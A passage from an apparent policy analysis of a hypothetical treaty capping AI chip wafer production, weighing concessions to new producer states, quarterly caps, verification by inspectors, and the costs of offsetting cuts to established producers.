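Each concession also encourages further claims. If five states each received an extra allowance for a 25,000-wafer plant, the total would rise from 100,000 to 225,000 and the cap would limit little. If the same five plants had to fit inside the cap, they would need 125,000 wafers, more than the whole permitted total. Even 5,000 wafers for each state would take a quarter of the established producers' quota, and the governments of those producers might be the ones to refuse. The parties can therefore use concessions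 to bring in one or two important states, but not every state that would like a chip industry.

### Limiting the damage

The parties could reduce the risk by fixing the quantity in AI wafers. An allowance of 60,000 AI wafers a year, an average of 5,000 a month, would let the entrant make up for a bad month but would not grow if the entrant built a second plant. However, at 25,000 wafers a month, the entrant could use the whole allowance in about ten weeks and then leave the treaty. A separate, smaller cap on each quarter would prevent this.

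An end date would help only if the treaty also specified what happened afterwards. The parties could let the entrant produce above the cap for ten years and then bring total production back within it. If the entrant had reached 25,000, the total would be 125,000, and cutting every producer by a fifth would leave the entrant with 20,000 and the others with 80,000. The alternative is to end the entrant's AI production. A plant that used a fifth of its wafers for AI might survive that, but a plant built around accelerators probably would not, and its government would press for an extension.

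Inspectors could detect an expansion fairly easily. US officials expected to spend little on monitoring the guardrails because new capacity needs expensive equipment, takes several years to start and attracts trade press coverage. Rapidus must install and calibrate more than 200 machines for its 2-nanometre line alone, according to *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up* (Tom's Hardware).

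Inspectors would find it harder to detect a plant that was already running switching from other chips to accelerators. Memory sales could reveal the switch, because only three companies make most of the memory that the accelerators would need. At 25 accelerators to a wafer, as assumed earlier, diverting 20,000 wafers a month would produce 500,000 accelerators a month. The owner could avoid buying the memory for a while by storing the dies until it had left the treaty, so inspectors would also have to count the wafers in the plant.

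Offsetting cuts are the only condition that keeps the total at 100,000 from the start. Established producers might also lose less from these cuts than they would claim, because TSMC could use the same lines to make phone chips. The earlier example assumed that an accelerator wafer earned $15,000 after running costs and any other wafer earned $9,000. On those figures, giving up 5,000 AI wafers a month would cost the established producers $360 million a year, and giving up 25,000 would cost $1.8 billion.

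If the entrant could fill its plant with other chips, it would lose the same $6,000 on every AI wafer it was not allowed to make, so moving quota to it would not make the industry as a whole richer. Established producers would be paying for the entrant's government to join the treaty and for a source of AI chips outside Taiwan, and they would probably ask their own governments to share the cost.
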